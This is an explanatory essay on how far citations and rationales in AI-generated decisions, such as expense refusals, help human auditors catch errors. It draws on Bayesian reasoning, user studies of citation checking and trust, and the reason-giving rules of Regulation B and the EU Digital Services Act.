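Before any check, the company could already be 90% confident in a verdict. Passing the lenient check adds only 3.4 percentage points. The lenient check passes right verdicts as often as the strict one, and adds less confidence only because it also passes more wrong ones. A script that confirms that E1 and E3 exist will pass nearly every verdict, right or wrong, so a pass adds almost no confidence. A failed check doesn't justify automatically reversing the verdict, since slightly more than half of the verdicts that fail the lenient check are right.

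Verdicts on contested claims are usually less accurate to begin with. If only 60% of the verdicts that employees appeal are right, one that passes the lenient check has a 70.4% chance of being right, and one that passes the strict check has a 93.4% chance. A company that advertises the accuracy of all its passed verdicts may therefore give a misleading impression of the ones employees appeal.

Passing a second check adds evidence only if that check can catch errors the first misses. If two lenient checks made independent mistakes, passing both would raise the 90% to 95.8%. But if the second check is a rerun and the model repeats all its errors, the figure stays at 93.4%, the same as after one check. All these calculations also assume that each claim has a right answer, so the probability is meaningless when E1 and E4 support opposite verdicts equally well.

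In a study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians each rated whether CORA's citations supported its answers to 192 multiple-choice questions. They did not know which answers were correct. A question passed if at least two physicians found at least one supporting citation. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions that passed and 65.8% of those that didn't.

We can recover the counts from these percentages and the overall pass rate of 80.2%. CORA answered 168 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and 143 of the correct answers (85%) and 11 of the incorrect ones (46%) passed. A pass therefore raised the probability that an answer was correct from 87.5% to 92.9%. That is useful, but closer to the lenient check in the invented example than to the strict one. The physicians also knew the subject, so their views on the right answer may have influenced their ratings, even though the researchers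 told them to judge the citations separately.

### How often people look at the sources

These probabilities assume that someone carries out the check, and few people do on the open web. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers collected the summaries in April and counted only the first three sources in each, so they may have missed some clicks, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

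People check somewhat more often when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students paid most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They still gave most systems satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. The study was small and preliminary.

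In a larger experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. Participants checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. This overstates how often they examined a source, because moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed a web address, counted as a check. But 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one, so the checks did not come from only a few people.

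None of these people were auditors, and an auditor deciding an appeal will presumably open the policy. But a manager who approves 60 claims on a Friday afternoon may behave more like someone searching the web. The format of the citations can encourage checking. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier studies found that people often ignore linked sources but may engage more with evidence built into the answer, for instance behind a dropdown button. Because E1 and E3 are so short, an expenses system can go further and print their full text under the verdict.

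### Whether citations help people catch errors

Even invalid citations can make people trust an answer more. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomized experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy they were. Adding reference links significantly increased trust, and broken, invalid or invented links increased it as much as valid ones.

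The average increase was significant on only three of the nine questions, those about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw the same kind of AI answer without links. The links therefore encouraged some examination, but invalid links produced as much trust as valid ones.

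Ding and colleagues gave some participants valid citations and others random ones, taken from answers to other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more overall, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. But they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When participants checked the random citations, their average trust rating was 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without any citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking seems to have removed the extra trust that random citations gave an answer, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

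Trust ratings don't show whether anyone would accept a wrong answer. There is some evidence that sources make people less likely to do so. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) appears to describe the same work, a think-aloud study followed by a large preregistered experiment, presented at a 2025 human-computer interaction conference.

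In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to auditing a verdict against a fixed document. They gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. The researchers had deliberately put plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

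| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation by a language model | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy ranged from 80.8% with explanations to 85.7% with the full article, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who read the explanations missed far more errors. Their accuracy on wrong answers was 1.18 standard deviations lower than that of people with the full article, and 1.78 lower than that of people with retrieved paragraphs. If 90% of verdicts were right and auditors accepted them at the rates in the table, an accepted verdict would be right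 93.7% of the time with an explanation, 96.9% with the full text and 97.5% with retrieved paragraphs.

The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A model that argued for both verdicts, or really checked for errors, might have done less harm. Still, a model that writes a rationale for its own refusal is also justifying an answer, so the result is a good reason to let auditors read the entries before the rationale.

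The retrieved paragraphs may also work less well for expenses than they did in this study. On answers that summarized or combined information, people were most accurate with the full article, though its lead over the paragraphs was small enough to be chance. The refusal of the taxi combines several entries, and a search that retrieved only three of the five entries could easily miss E3. Because the policy is so short, the auditor should have all of it.

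Chanda and colleagues studied how experts respond when a citation seems to support the wrong answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources, rated the sources, and decided whether to change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both.

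| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer helped physicians when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. The second row has only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The physicians themselves rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call its sources supportive. In that case, the citation didn't cause the change of mind. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of CORA's advice or of thinking again.

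These studies conflict less than they seem to. A source can expose an error if it contradicts the answer and the reader opens it. A source that is on the right subject but doesn't establish the answer may make an error harder to notice. Chanda and colleagues suspect that their physicians had trouble telling these two kinds of source apart. The verdict "Reimburse, citing E2 and E4" could mislead an auditor in the same way.

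A company can measure how often its own auditors approve wrong verdicts that have plausible citations. It could tell the auditors that it will add some deliberately wrong verdicts of this kind to the claims they review, then count how many they approve. It could also count how many sound verdicts they reject, to get the other rate used in Bayes' rule.

### What kind of reasons the law requires

An auditor also has to know whether the reasons in the employee's letter are supposed to be the grounds on which the company defends the refusal or the factors that produced it. No general rule settles this for every automated decision, but two laws from other fields set different standards.

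In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that turns down an application to give the applicant specific reasons, including the principal ones, or explain how to request them. The creditor cannot meet this requirement just by citing its internal standards or policies, or by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter reporting only a score of 0.83 would therefore be insufficient.

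Regulation B's official interpretation adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant wouldn't understand its relevance. However, the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can just list "length of residence".

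Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers companies that host other people's content, such as social networks. If a company removes a post or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must normally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. For a breach of its terms, the company must identify the contractual ground it relied on and explain why the content is incompatible with it. This closely resembles a verdict that cites an entry and applies it to the case. The statement must also include the facts and circumstances the company relied on, disclose any use of automation in the decision, and be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively.

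Neither law applies to taxi expenses, but the sales employee's claim shows how they differ. In the earlier example, the refusals cited only E1 and E3, although being in sales had made a refusal more likely. A duty like Regulation B's would require the company to name her department if it was a principal reason for the refusal. A letter that cited E1 and E3 and explained about the shuttle would give the ground and explanation required by a duty like Article 17's. Whether the letter would also have to mention her department depends on whether "relied on" refers to the facts the company invokes or to all the facts that influenced the decision. Article 17 doesn't define the phrase.

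An auditor can check the explanation of a contractual ground mostly by reading the terms and the content, but checking which factors a creditor considered takes evidence about how the system reached its result. For scoring systems, the official interpretation of Regulation B accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. One is to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed. This works because the system scores each factor. A language model doesn't produce such scores, so a lender that copied the model's citations into its notices would need other evidence that the cited factors were the ones considered, such as the results of rerunning the model with an entry deleted or one fact changed.

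The laws also leave different records for later audits. Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep a consumer's credit application for 25 months, along with the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to submit their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can use the database to look for inconsistent explanations across thousands of decisions, but they can't rerun a decision from its statement of reasons alone, because the statement doesn't contain the prompt and the other inputs.

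When a refusal takes effect automatically, the company should meet both standards as far as it can. The letter should cite the entries and explain how they apply, because the employee needs grounds she can dispute. The company should also test a sample of claims for influences that the letters don't mention.
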